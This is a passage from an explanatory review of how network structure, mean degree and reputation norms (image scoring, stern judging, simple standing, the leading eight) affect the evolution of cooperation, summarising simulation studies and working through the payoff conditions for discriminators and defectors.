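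Vilone, Sánchez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2010), in *Random topologies and the emergence of cooperation*, studied networks across the whole range from a ring to a complete graph. They linked 1,000 agents in a ring, each to the agents on either side, and then added each missing link with probability p. Above a p of about 0.002, the added links outnumber the original ones and the network behaves much like an Erdős–Rényi graph. Half the agents began as cooperators, and each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had earned more.

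On the bare ring, about 14% of agents cooperated in the end. Adding links raised cooperation to a broad plateau, from p = 0.002 to 0.2 for T = 1.05 and from 0.002 to 0.02 for T = 1.25. No agents cooperated in the complete graph. A gentler update rule, in which agents look at one random neighbour and are more likely to copy it the further it is ahead, produced less cooperation but the same overall pattern.

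In terms of mean degree, the plateau runs from about 4 to 200 at the lower temptation and from about 4 to 22 at the higher one. The b/c > k rule would put the upper limits at 21 and 5. Cooperation lasted well beyond those limits, but this doesn't refute the rule, because Vilone and colleagues began with 500 cooperators instead of one, used a milder game and made agents respond strongly to payoffs. Their result shows that the "intermediate" degree at which cooperation thrives doesn't have to be small.

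Durán and Mulet (2003), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, propose an explanation for the peak. Extra links give both cooperators and defectors more cooperating neighbours, which strengthens whichever side is already winning where the two meet. When everyone has k neighbours, a cooperator with one more cooperating neighbour than a nearby defector always earns more than that defector if T < k/(k − 1). Substituting b/(b − c) for T gives b/c > k again, even though this model uses a quite different update rule. At T = 1.25, the condition holds for up to four neighbours. Consistent with this, cooperation in their simulations rose as the number of neighbours increased from two to four, and fell slowly after five.

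Random graphs with uneven degrees have no single threshold of this kind. Durán and Mulet found more cooperation on them than on graphs where everyone had six neighbours, because well-connected cooperators could keep cooperating when the temptation to defect was high. *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* concludes the opposite, that equal degrees favour cooperation most. The different payoffs probably explain much of this disagreement. In the donation game a cooperator gives up some payoff for each additional link, while in Durán and Mulet's game even a hundred links to defectors would not lower its payoff.

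In *Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the mean degree of Erdős–Rényi graphs with about a million agents. For each of three temptations to defect, cooperation peaked and then declined as mean degree increased, as expected if the graph was approaching a well-mixed population. But the agents played two games at once, and success in one affected copying in the other, so cooperation may peak at a different mean degree in a single game.

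Fewer links don't help in every model. Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, let 50 agents walk along the links and leave groups that contained too many defectors. In that model cooperators do best on the complete graph, and other networks give the same outcomes as the complete graph once their mean degree is high enough. An agent who can walk away from defectors has less need of a sheltered neighbourhood. (Refusing to help them is another way of avoiding exploitation, which is where reputation comes in.)

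### What a surviving cluster looks like

In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) recorded the shape of every surviving cooperative cluster on a random graph of 10,000 agents with eight neighbours each. Half the agents began as cooperators, and everyone copied their most successful neighbour. About 91% cooperated at T = 1.10, 64% at T = 1.15 and 19% at T = 1.45. At T = 1.55 and above, only about one agent in a thousand did. The decline begins near Durán and Mulet's threshold of k/(k − 1), which is 1.14 for eight neighbours.

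At high temptation, nearly all the surviving cooperators belonged to stars. The most common stars had one central cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperated, or two such centres joined together. The centre of a star earns 8. A cooperator at the tip earns only 1, less than the defectors around it, but it keeps cooperating because it sees that the centre earns 8 and copies it. The star doesn't grow because the defectors outside it can see only the lower-earning tips.

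Complete stars are stable at every temptation Segovia-Martin tried, but they are rare because they seldom form. Suppose the temptation is T = 1.6 and a central cooperator has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3. A neighbouring defector with no other cooperator to exploit earns 1.6 and switches to cooperation. If that defector also touches one stray cooperator, it earns 3.2 and keeps defecting. A few scattered cooperators can therefore prevent a cluster from converting nearby defectors, because they raise those defectors' payoffs.

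### Adding reputation

Discriminators would refuse to help any of those defectors they recognised. The following calculation illustrates roughly how much difference this makes. It was made for this reference and does not come from a study.

Suppose each agent meets each of its k neighbours twice, once as donor and once as recipient. A share f of an agent's neighbours are discriminators and the rest are unconditional defectors. A discriminator recognises a defector with probability q and refuses to help it; if it fails to recognise the defector, it helps. Discriminators always help one another, and refusing a defector doesn't harm their reputation.

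Per neighbour, a discriminator gains f(b − c) from its dealings with other discriminators and loses (1 − f)(1 − q)c to defectors it fails to recognise. A defector gains f(1 − q)b from discriminators who fail to recognise it. If both have the same f, the discriminator earns more when

f(b − c) − (1 − f)(1 − q)c > f(1 − q)b,

which rearranges to

q > c / (c + f(b − c)).

If all the neighbours are discriminators, f = 1 and the condition becomes q > c/b, the threshold for a population that already cooperates. The smaller f is, the more often discriminators must recognise defectors, because they have fewer good partners to make up for the help they give to unrecognised defectors.

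In a fully connected population, f is the discriminators' share of the whole population. With b = 3 and c = 1, a seed of 5% needs q above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The seed's arrangement doesn't matter, because everyone is a neighbour of everyone else.

On a sparse random graph, it matters much more how the cooperators are arranged. Suppose the same 5% (15 agents out of 300) form a connected cluster. Short loops are rare in such a graph, so the cluster is nearly a tree. A tree with n members has n − 1 links, and each link joins two members, so a member has on average just under two neighbours inside the cluster. This makes f about 2/k. The required q is then 0.5 at k = 4 and 0.83 at k = 20.

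If the 15 discriminators were scattered at random over the same graph, about 5% of each one's neighbours would be discriminators, however few links there were, and the required q would again be 0.91. Cutting links therefore helps only when something, such as local copying, keeps the discriminators next to each other.

The condition also gives the share of discriminators needed for a given q. If discriminators recognise four defectors in five, f must be above 0.125. In a complete graph of 300 agents, that means about 38 discriminators. On a large random graph with a mean degree below 16, a connected cluster of almost any size would be enough.

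The tree approximation gets worse as links are added. A group of 15 connected agents in a population of 300 should have about one link beyond the tree at k = 4 and about six at k = 20. At k = 20, the extra links raise f from 0.10 to about 0.13 and lower the required q to 0.79. As a separate check, the formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues for a population with 5% cooperators gives f = 0.37 at k = 4 and 0.10 at k = 20, so the required q is 0.58 and 0.83, respectively. Their formula describes agents without reputations, but the results are similar.

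### Who is next to whom at the boundary

The calculation compares a discriminator and a defector with equally many discriminator neighbours, but these numbers are rarely equal at real boundaries. A defector beside a tree-like cluster often has only one neighbour in it, while a discriminator inside the cluster has two or more good partners. A discriminator at a tip of the tree has only one. The table gives the q above which the discriminator earns more in each case, again for b = 3 and c = 1.

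| Discriminator neighbours | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator has 2, defector has 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Discriminator has 2, defector has 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Discriminator has 1, defector has 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

At k = 4, the requirement varies from 0.20 to 0.67 along the boundary, so the single figure of 0.5 leaves out much of the variation. A cluster might survive in the middle but lose its tips. At k = 20, the figures are closer together and all high.

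If q is zero in the middle row, discriminators help everyone, so they are unconditional cooperators. A discriminator with one more good neighbour than its rival then earns more only if b/c > k, which is the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. With b/c = 3 and k = 4, an unconditional cooperator in this position earns less than its rival, but a discriminator earns more if it recognises more than one in five defectors.

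Some of the assumptions favour discriminators. Half the neighbours of a typical cluster member are defectors at k = 4, and nine in ten are at k = 20, so members often refuse to help. The calculation therefore holds only if the reputation rule excuses these refusals, as simple standing and stern judging do, and if neighbours agree about who the defectors are. It also compares only earnings, but Ohtsuki and colleagues found that whether higher earners spread can depend on the update rule.

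The calculation also treats q and k as independent, but they may not be. An agent with four neighbours deals with each often and can learn from experience who refuses. An agent with twenty has less experience of each but may hear more about them from others. If q rises quickly enough with k, the advantage of the sparse network could shrink or disappear.

### Why too few links leave cooperation stranded

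Strategies spread along links, so cutting links can help cooperators only up to a point, even though b/c > k and f = 2/k both seem to imply that a lower k is always better. Below a mean degree of 1, an Erdős–Rényi graph has no giant component, so a strategy cannot spread to most of the population. At k = 0.5, about 61% of agents have no neighbours, and the average agent is in a component of two agents, counting itself. At k = 2 there is a giant component, but it holds only about 80% of the population.

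A fragment of discriminators can keep cooperating indefinitely because no defector can reach it, but nobody outside can copy it either. A fragment of defectors also stays as it is, because its members never see anyone doing better. The final level of cooperation then depends mostly on where each strategy happened to start. Even when k is slightly above 1, single links connect much of the giant component, and one agent who doesn't switch strategies can stop cooperation from spreading to everyone beyond it.

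Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, studied this on lattices with some sites left empty. When very few sites were occupied, about half the agents cooperated, but only because half had cooperated at the start and most had no neighbours. With somewhat more agents, defectors found cooperators to exploit and cooperation fell. As density increased further, cooperation rose again unless the temptation to defect was too high, and it peaked just above the percolation threshold, the density at which a connected path of agents first spans the lattice. Beyond the peak, more neighbours mainly helped the defectors. The corresponding threshold in an Erdős–Rényi graph is a mean degree of k = 1, but lattices have many more short loops, so the height and position of the peak may differ.

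They then changed the learning rule so that each agent chose the action with the highest payoff given what its neighbours were doing, instead of copying a neighbour. The peak disappeared, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation fell as the lattice filled up. This is good evidence that the peak depends on imitation links holding together, not just on having few partners.

If the play network stayed fragmented but agents could copy anyone in the population, discriminators could spread from one fragment to another. But new discriminators would appear among strangers instead of next to the agents they had copied, so f would drift back towards the discriminators' share of the whole population. For a seed of 5%, the required q would return to about 0.91.

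## What happens to cooperation as each agent gets more neighbours?

In their ring simulation of 400 agents, Sasaki and colleagues raised each agent's number of neighbours from 2 to 400, at which point everyone is connected to everyone else (strictly, each agent has only 399 others). Every agent already had an opinion of the whole population, so extra links gave it more partners and more agents to copy, but no new information.

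The 20 runs each lasted 500 generations of 50 periods, with errors 1% of the time. The simulations tested the four judging rules one at a time against unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, both with a shared record and with private opinions.

### The edge of a block

When Sasaki and colleagues removed reputation, no cooperative cluster formed at any degree. Any cooperation in their other runs therefore needs reputation, because the ring alone does not produce it.

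Comparing agents at the edge of a cluster suggests why. On a ring of degree k, an agent's neighbours are the k/2 nearest agents on each side. Put a block of unconditional cooperators next to a block of defectors. The last cooperator and the first defector each have k/2 cooperating neighbours, so they receive the same amount of help. But the cooperator also loses c for each of the k neighbours it helps, so its payoff is lower by kc, however large b is. These two agents are neighbours and may copy each other, much as in the update rule under which Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation. At degree 2, this comparison is the full explanation. At higher degrees it is only part of it, because an agent can also copy cooperators from deeper inside the block, who earn more.

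Discriminators change the sum. Let G be the chance that a discriminator regards another discriminator as good, and B the chance that it regards a defector as good. The last discriminator in a block receives (k/2)Gb and pays (k/2)(G + B)c. The first defector beyond it receives (k/2)Bb. The k/2 cancels, and the discriminator earns more when

(G − B)/(G + B) > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators must look good more than twice as often as defectors. Sasaki and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it helps explain their results, because each judging rule produces its own G and B.

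Degree still matters, because the argument holds only for a block of discriminators longer than k/2. Two side by side are enough at degree 2, but degree 100 requires 51 in a row, which practically never happens when each agent starts with one of three strategies at random. A dense ring therefore starts out much like a well-mixed population.

### Four rules with a shared record

Image scoring fails when each agent has many neighbours. This may be because a discriminator always takes on its recipient's reputation, so a defector's bad reputation can pass from one discriminator to the next, one link per turn.

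How far it gets depends on the degree. Fifty turns as donor make a random walk of fifty steps, which typically covers about 7 places on the ring at degree 2, 11 at degree 4 and 44 at degree 20. At degree 100 it covers about 200, the maximum distance between two agents on a ring of 400. If everyone starts a generation with a good reputation, agents in the middle of a long block keep theirs until the generation ends at low degree, but the middle is not protected at high degree. Discriminators refuse one another, while unconditional cooperators keep their good reputations by helping everyone, and defectors can exploit the unconditional cooperators.

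Under shunning, discriminators took over the population, but the rate of cooperation reached at most about 0.6. This is close to the one half that a well-mixed population of shunning discriminators settles at when errors are rare. Shunning and image scoring assign the same reputations to discriminators, so bad reputations spread just as easily under both. The two norms differ in how they treat unconditional cooperators, who lose their good reputation under shunning as soon as they help someone bad. Helping everyone who asks lowers their payoff without earning them a better reputation, so they can't displace the discriminators. Because the discriminators often refuse each other, judging success by their share of the population would greatly overrate shunning.

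Stern judging does well when everyone shares one record of reputations, because a discriminator at the edge of a block can refuse to cooperate with neighbouring defectors and still keep its good reputation. G therefore stays close to 1, and bad reputations don't spread into the block. Simple standing has the same advantage.

Both rules are weaker at the edge between discriminators and defectors, because a defector can gain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. Suppose half of a defector's neighbours are good discriminators and the other half are defectors in the same position. The defector looks good only after refusing a bad defector, so the probability that it looks good is B = ½(1 − B), which gives B = 1/3. Discriminators at the edge then earn more than defectors if b > 2c. This condition is stricter than the one for keeping out a rare defector, but still easy to meet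 compared with b/c > k.

The paper is less clear about how the benefit needed for cooperation changes with degree in general. Sasaki and colleagues describe the change in one sentence and conclude in the next that sparse networks favour cooperation, but the first sentence, read literally, implies the opposite. They are clear that high degree hurts image scoring, and that it also hurts stern judging when opinions are private. Their text does not support a wider claim in either direction about the required benefit.

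### Four rules with private opinions

When agents hold private opinions, disagreements multiply under stern judging. In the ring simulation with private opinions, stern judging sustained cooperation only when each agent had few neighbours and the benefit of cooperation was high.

The edge condition shows why the benefit must be high. If discriminators look good 55% of the time and defectors 45%, then (G − B)/(G + B) is 0.1 and b must exceed 10c. Acting on opinions that are barely better than chance can still be worthwhile if the benefit of help is large enough relative to its cost.

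The effect of degree is less obvious. Kawakatsu and colleagues' equations for the growth of disagreement describe a well-mixed population and do not include degree, so they give no reason to expect fewer disputes on a sparse ring. However, a sparse ring can keep discriminators next to each other. At the edge of a block of discriminators, half of an agent's partners are discriminators, however rare they are elsewhere. In a well-mixed population of one-tenth discriminators and nine-tenths defectors, with the same 55% and 45% opinions, discriminators would do better than defectors only if b exceeded 46c. Repeated interactions with the same few neighbours may also help.

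Simple standing was the most robust of the four rules. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its tolerance, which fits the earlier calculation that disagreement fades under simple standing instead of doubling.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Hilbe and colleagues, in whose well-mixed population simple standing almost never prevailed. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Hilbe and colleagues' observers made more mistakes than those in the ring simulation and missed some encounters, while the ring's observers missed none. Agents on the ring also played with and copied only those nearby, so defectors who gained a good reputation by refusing one another could exploit only the discriminators within reach. Nobody has shown which of these differences is responsible. The rule ranked most robust on the ring was also compared with only three others,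 none of which was among the three that produced lasting cooperation for Hilbe and colleagues.

Comparing rules one at a time may also understate what the weaker ones contribute. Yamamoto (2019), in *An analysis of co-evolution dynamics of norms and cooperation in regular networks*, let several judging rules coexist and evolve together. When agents had many neighbours, cooperation could not evolve without rules that earlier work had dismissed as unable to sustain it. A rule that cannot sustain cooperation can still be needed to start it. Image scoring fails when agents have many neighbours and it is the only rule, but that does not mean a densely linked society would do better if nobody used it.

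### Cycles on the thinnest ring

Sasaki and colleagues saw cycles on the ring at degree 2. A cluster on the ring is an unbroken run of agents, so it can grow or shrink only at its two ends. There are three kinds of border, and each is easy to work out when the record is shared and accurate.

- A defector next to a run of unconditional cooperators gets b from the nearest one, which itself earns b − 2c. Defectors advance.
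- A discriminator next to a run of defectors earns b − c from the partner on its other side, while the defector gets nothing. Discriminators advance.
- A discriminator next to an unconditional cooperator earns the same as its neighbour so long as everyone has a good reputation, so the border drifts at random.

Defectors spread into areas held by cooperators, discriminators spread into areas held by defectors, and unconditional cooperators can then drift back into the areas discriminators have taken over. Nowak and Sigmund's well-mixed population went through similar cycles, but the whole population shifted together, whereas different stretches of a thin ring can be at different stages at the same time.

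The borders between groups of agents with different strategies become less distinct as each agent gets more neighbours. An agent with degree 20 can copy another agent ten places away, so a new discriminator may appear well beyond the border, among agents that use other strategies. A fully connected population has no borders.

### Why a ring is not a random graph

The ring results can't be applied directly to an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree, because a ring lattice differs from a random graph in almost everything except degree. Links on a ring join only nearby agents, so an agent's neighbours are mostly neighbours of each other, and it takes many steps to reach the far side.

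The table compares the ring and the random graph for 400 agents. The last two rows apply the earlier condition, q > c/(c + f(b − c)), to a connected group of 15 discriminators among defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1. This group is a solid block on the ring and nearly a tree on the random graph.

| 400 agents | Degree 4 | Degree 10 | Degree 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering coefficient, ring | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
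| Clustering coefficient, random graph | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Average steps between agents, ring | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Typical steps between agents, random graph | about 4 | 2 to 3 | 2 |
| Required q, block on the ring | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Required q, tree on the random graph | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Increasing the number of neighbours from 4 to 20 on the random graph raises the required q most of the way to the well-mixed value of 0.91. On the ring, the required q hardly changes, because the extra links mostly go to other members of the block. A degree at which discriminators easily hold out on a ring could therefore be far too high on a random graph. Image scoring should also do worse on a random graph, because nearly everyone is within a few links of a defector, whereas on a ring of degree 4 a bad reputation spreads only about 11 places in fifty turns.

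Segovia-Martin's simulations, which did not include reputation, give some direct evidence of how much the arrangement of neighbours matters. He ran the same game on the random graph and on a square grid, with eight neighbours per agent in both, counting diagonals on the grid. Cooperation on the random graph had almost disappeared by a temptation of T = 1.55. On the grid, 43% of agents still cooperated at T = 1.60 and 21% at T = 1.65, and cooperation did not collapse until about T = 1.67.

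Cooperation does better on the grid because cooperators can form solid blocks. In a three-by-three block, the centre agent earns 8, those in the middle of a side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. If 3T is below 5, that defector sees a cooperator earning more and switches, so the block grows. Above T = 5/3 the block stops growing but survives, because its outer members still see the centre agent earning 8. Such blocks cannot form on a random graph, because an agent's neighbours are rarely linked.

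The small-world graph lies between the two kinds of graph. The usual method of building one, due to Watts and Strogatz, starts with a ring lattice and rewires each link, with some probability, to a randomly chosen agent. A little rewiring greatly shortens the paths between agents but keeps most of the shared neighbours. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) compares a ring with its rewired version in a game without reputation. Agents pay into a common pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor r, and everyone in the group gets an equal share. When agents chose whom to copy by payoff alone, both networks ended in complete defection at r = 2 or less. Above that, the small-world graph had less cooperation than the ring and matched it only at r = 4 or more.

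### When reputation works like a bonus

In several recent models of lattices and small-world graphs, reputation raises an agent's earnings or makes others more likely to copy it. Agents cooperate with either all their neighbours or none, so they don't refuse particular recipients because of a bad record. Reputation here is closer to a bonus for good conduct than to indirect reciprocity, so these models are only loosely relevant to the ring results. They do show whether rewiring moves the point at which defection replaces cooperation.

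*Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares a square lattice with a small-world graph, each with 1,600 agents and an average of four neighbours per agent. If two neighbours both cooperate, they next play a donation game with a large benefit. If either defects, they play one with a smaller benefit. An agent's reputation tends to rise with the number of cooperators around it, whatever the agent does, and reputation accounts for a fifth of the chance that others copy the agent. With the cost of cooperating set at c = 1, both networks reached full cooperation once the two benefits differed by more than 1.6, with no visible difference in this threshold between the networks.

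Much of the result here comes from the game itself. When the benefits differ by more than c, two steady cooperators each earn more than a defector gets from a cooperator in the poorer game, so the temptation to defect is already gone. Zhang and colleagues also found that reputation mattered less than the difference between the games. They increased that difference in steps of 0.2, so they could have missed a smaller shift between the networks.

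*Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewiring affected how quickly cooperation was established more than its final level. In its version of the common-pool game, an agent's reputation partly reflects its neighbours' reputations, and a group led by a reputable agent gets a larger return on its contributions. When that return was high to begin with, the square lattice and the small-world graph gave almost the same results. When it was low, shortcuts in the small-world graph kept mixing cooperators with defectors, so cooperative clusters took longer to form and a run that stopped too early would have favoured the lattice. Once the clusters had formed, though, cooperation generally settled at a slightly higher level than on the lattice.

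The clearest shift appears in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (August 2026), where Li, Li and colleagues split the common pool into an equal share for everyone and a share that depends on scores from neighbours. Cooperators get positive scores and defectors negative ones. These scores build up into a reputation, and agents are more likely to copy others with higher reputations. Li, Li and colleagues compared five ways of splitting the pool, with r = 3.

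| Part of the pool that depends on scores | Square lattice | Small-world graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defection | Defection |
| 10% | Cooperation dips, then recovers | Cooperation fails |
| 20% | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| 30% or 40% | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

The minimum share of the pool that must depend on scores for cooperation is somewhere between 0 and 10% on the lattice, and between 10% and 20% on the small-world graph. Li and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that their mechanism works on different networks. That is fair for most of the range, but the networks differ only at 10%, the row nearest the tipping point, where one would expect the network to matter.

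Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, report what looks like a larger effect. Their agents gain reputation by cooperating, lose it by defecting, and get access to a more valuable game if their reputation is above average. How likely an agent is to be copied depends on m times its payoff plus (1 − m) times its reputation. When m is small, cooperators spread simply because reputation counts for so much. As m rises, payoffs count for more, and cooperation collapses when m reaches about 0.4 on a square lattice and about 0.25 on a small-world graph.

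Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to information spreading faster along shortcuts, but the number of neighbours could account for all of it. Agents in their small-world graph had ten neighbours on average, while a square lattice usually has four. In their model, payoffs add up over encounters, but reputation cannot exceed 2 however many neighbours an agent has. If a defector's lead in payoff grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, going from four to ten would by itself lower the critical m from 0.4 to about 0.21. Half the links in their small-world graph were also rewired at random, which makes it much closer to a random graph than the lightly rewired networks of the other studies.

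## In random graphs, does sparse information or local imitation matter more?

On the ring that Sasaki and colleagues studied, agents could meet and copy only their neighbours but had an opinion of everyone. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, studied nearly the opposite case on an Erdős–Rényi graph. Their agents could meet anyone, but could copy only their neighbours and ask only their neighbours about a partner.

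In this model, the reliability of information matters most. Cooperation rises from almost none to nearly complete as witnesses observe a larger share of each other's acts. The number of links matters much less, and only under some judging rules. However, a sparse graph in this model limits copying but not information, so the model answers only part of the question.

### Meeting strangers and asking their neighbours

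The standard run has 300 agents and a density (the probability p that any two agents are linked) of 0.038, so the mean degree is 11.4. In each time step, two agents drawn at random from the whole population play a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. After each encounter, another random pair plays with probability 0.99, so a step has about 100 encounters on average, and each agent takes part in about 0.67 of them on average.

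Only about 4% of these encounters are between neighbours. Any two agents meet about once in 450 steps, so direct reciprocity plays almost no part, unlike on the ring. The b/c > k rule doesn't apply either, because cooperators get nearly all their help from non-neighbours.

Suppose Ada meets Bo. With global reputation, she consults a public record, and with local reputation, she asks a random neighbour of Bo's. That neighbour witnessed each of Bo's acts with probability δ and misread each act it witnessed with probability ν. If it missed Bo's latest act, it relies on what it saw earlier. Ada can't use her own memory of Bo, because Podder and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of third-party opinion.

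Imitation also comes in two versions. With global imitation, agents compare the average payoffs of the two competing strategies across the whole population and tend to switch to the better one. With local imitation, each agent copies, with probability α = 0.1 per step, the neighbour who earned the most in that step.

In most runs, everyone starts with the same judging rule, and unconditional defectors then enter about once every ten steps for up to 2,000 steps. These runs therefore test whether cooperation can last, not whether it can start.

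### Three groups within the leading eight

Unlike the four judging rules compared so far, a rule in this family can also take the donor's own reputation into account. It specifies how to judge the donor in eight situations (a good or bad donor helps or refuses a good or bad recipient) and whether the donor should help in each of the four combinations of reputations. With two options for each, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that eight of them, known as the leading eight, could keep cooperation stable when reputations are public.

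All eight rules agree on five of the judgments. Helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own standing. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The remaining three judgments can each be good or bad, which gives eight rules. Podder and colleagues sort the rules into three groups by what happens when two bad agents meet.

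| Group | What a bad agent does to another bad agent | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Helps | Good | Bad | Standing, consistent standing |
| II | Refuses | Depends on the rule | Good | Simple standing, stern judging and two others |
| III | Refuses | Bad | Bad | Staying, judging |

Like simple standing, Group II rules have the weakness that two defectors with bad reputations both regain good ones when they refuse to cooperate with each other. This happens more often when there are more defectors.

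Group I has a smaller weakness. An agent who has lost its good reputation by mistake will help any bad agent, even a defector, in order to regain it. Under group III, a bad agent can recover only by helping a good one, which a defector never does.

The private-reputation results of Hilbe and colleagues show a similar split. All three rules that produced lasting cooperation in their simulations belong to group I or III, while simple standing and stern judging belong to group II. The exception is judging, a group III rule under which their agents ended up condemning everyone. In Podder and colleagues' model, group III does best. The difference probably arises because each encounter in that model produces one verdict, which neighbours either receive or miss, so a strict rule doesn't set off a chain of private disagreements.

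### More neighbours to copy a defector

In their supplement, Podder and colleagues raised the density of the random graph until it was complete. With global imitation, cooperation stayed at about 95–97%. With local imitation, groups I and III also stayed close to full cooperation. Only group II declined, falling to 60–65% cooperation in the complete graph.

Under local evolution, the supplement by Podder and colleagues shows that cooperation declines as density increases for the four rules of group II, with practically no decline for the other four. They therefore describe the result too broadly in the main text, where they write that cooperation decreases "in general".

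The proposed explanation for the decline is the number of agents who see a defector succeed. Suppose a defector has just exploited someone and earned more than anyone else its neighbours can see. In the standard graph, it has about 11 neighbours, and with α = 0.1 about one of them copies it in that step. In the complete graph, all 299 other agents see it and about 30 copy it. It is harder to be the top earner among 300 agents than among a dozen, but far more agents copy a defector that manages it.

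This mechanism does little damage under groups I and III because a defector's success is brief. Once its refusal is recorded, the defector cannot regain a good reputation, so agents who copied it soon earn nothing and switch back. Under group II, the new defectors meet one another, regain good reputations and keep earning.

Local and global imitation in this model differ in their copying rules as well as their reach. On the complete graph, both let each agent see the whole population, yet group II ends at 60–65% cooperation under local imitation and about 96% under global imitation. This difference must come from the copying rules. Under local imitation, agents copy the single highest earner, who may be a lucky defector, whereas global imitation compares average payoffs, which also count the defectors who earned nothing. The decline in cooperation under local imitation is still a real effect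 of density, since nothing else changes along the sweep.

The sweep leaves out the sparsest random graphs. Podder and colleagues require a connected graph in which everyone has at least two neighbours, because otherwise there might be no third party to ask. In an ordinary Erdős–Rényi graph of 300 agents with mean degree 4, about 27 agents would have fewer than two neighbours, so such a graph would almost never qualify. They did test networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, from two to ten, and cooperation stayed high, though it was slightly lower at two.

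### How much witnesses have to see

Podder and colleagues ran the density sweep with δ = 1 and ν = 0, meaning that neighbours witnessed every act and never misread one. Under these settings, local reputation is as good as a public record because any neighbour an agent asks has the right answer. We would therefore expect the two kinds of reputation to give similar results, as they did in that sweep.

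Lowering δ makes a much larger difference than adding or removing links. The table gives the results for local reputation at the standard density of 0.038.

| Chance that a neighbour witnesses an act (δ) | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost no cooperation | Almost no cooperation | Almost no cooperation |
| 0.2 | Little or none | Little or none | About 50% |
| 0.3 | Nearly full | 25–35% with global imitation, none with local | Nearly full |
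| 0.4 or more | High | High | High |

How often a new defector still receives help partly explains where the thresholds fall. When an agent with a good reputation switches to defection and meets its nth partner after the switch, the neighbour whom that partner asks has missed all n − 1 earlier refusals with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing these probabilities over all partners gives 1/δ, the expected number of times the defector gets help before it loses its good reputation. This is once at δ = 1, 2.5 times at δ = 0.4 and ten times at δ = 0.1.

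At two-thirds of an encounter per step, ten encounters take about 15 steps, so other agents have plenty of time to notice and copy the defector. Each agent that does so also starts with the good reputation it earned as a cooperator. Defection can therefore spread like an infection if reputations update too slowly.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the condition q > c/b would require donors to know a recipient's record more than half the time. Cooperation survives with less information here because old verdicts persist. But agents in this model can change strategy, so an old record misleads donors about agents who have just become defectors.

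Whether local imitation helps depends on the group and on δ. For group III, local imitation always produces more cooperation than global imitation, by up to 40 percentage points when δ is between 0.05 and 0.25. Global imitation produces more cooperation for group I when δ is between 0.14 and 0.30, and for group II when δ is between 0.18 and 0.38. Outside those ranges, local imitation has a small advantage. So when information is scarce, copying neighbours helps agents who follow a strict rule but may hurt those who follow a more lenient one.

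Misreading an act has a similar effect to missing one. At δ = 0.6, all three groups eventually fail to sustain cooperation as ν rises, and group III lasts longest. For group I, making either reputation or imitation local reduced the amount of misreading that cooperation could survive. Faster imitation also favours defectors, since a larger α lets more agents copy a defector before its reputation reflects its defection.

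Image scoring is simpler than any of the leading eight rules, but it depends on information in the same way. *Image scoring in ad-hoc networks* tested it on complete, random and scale-free graphs. The intended application was wireless devices that relay each other's messages. Selfish behaviour became more dominant as incomplete information led to more wrong decisions.

### Larger populations and other intruders

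With global imitation, cooperation declined as the population grew, especially under group II. With local imitation, it held steady up to 800 agents, the largest population that Podder and colleagues tested systematically. Much of this difference comes from the set-up, so it is not strong evidence that large societies need local learning. Each step has about 100 encounters regardless of population size, so the average agent has two-thirds of an encounter per step in a population of 300, but only a quarter in a population of 800.

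Podder and colleagues themselves explain that, with fewer encounters per agent, there is too little mutual help to compete with a defector's occasional large gain. A fairer test of population size would keep the number of encounters per agent constant.

They also started some runs with many defectors and let no more enter. Group II lost its dominance once defectors made up about 25% of the starting population with global imitation, or 40% with local imitation. Groups I and III usually took over even when a large majority began as defectors. This is consistent with the condition derived earlier for discriminators among defectors, q > c/(c + f(b − c)), which holds for any share f of discriminators above zero if q = 1. With perfect information, discriminators do not need a cluster, so these runs do not show that a sparse graph helps cooperation get started.

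Global imitation makes the takeover especially fast because of how Podder and colleagues calculate the chance of switching. They divide the difference between the two average payoffs by their sum, counting negative averages as zero, and multiply the result by α. If defectors earn nothing, the fraction equals 1 whenever cooperators earn anything, so defectors are as likely to switch when cooperators average 0.01 as when they average 1.

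Two further results weaken the case for local imitation. When several defectors entered in every step, all three groups collapsed at a lower rate of entry with local imitation than with global. Global imitation eliminated unconditional cooperators, but with local imitation they coexisted with the rule's followers and, if they kept entering, eventually displaced those followers in runs of 20,000 steps. Podder and colleagues tested unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors separately. If both could enter a population, local imitation might let the cooperators spread first and the defectors exploit them afterwards, as in the cycles Nowak and Sigmund described in well-mixed populations.

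### When information has to travel along links

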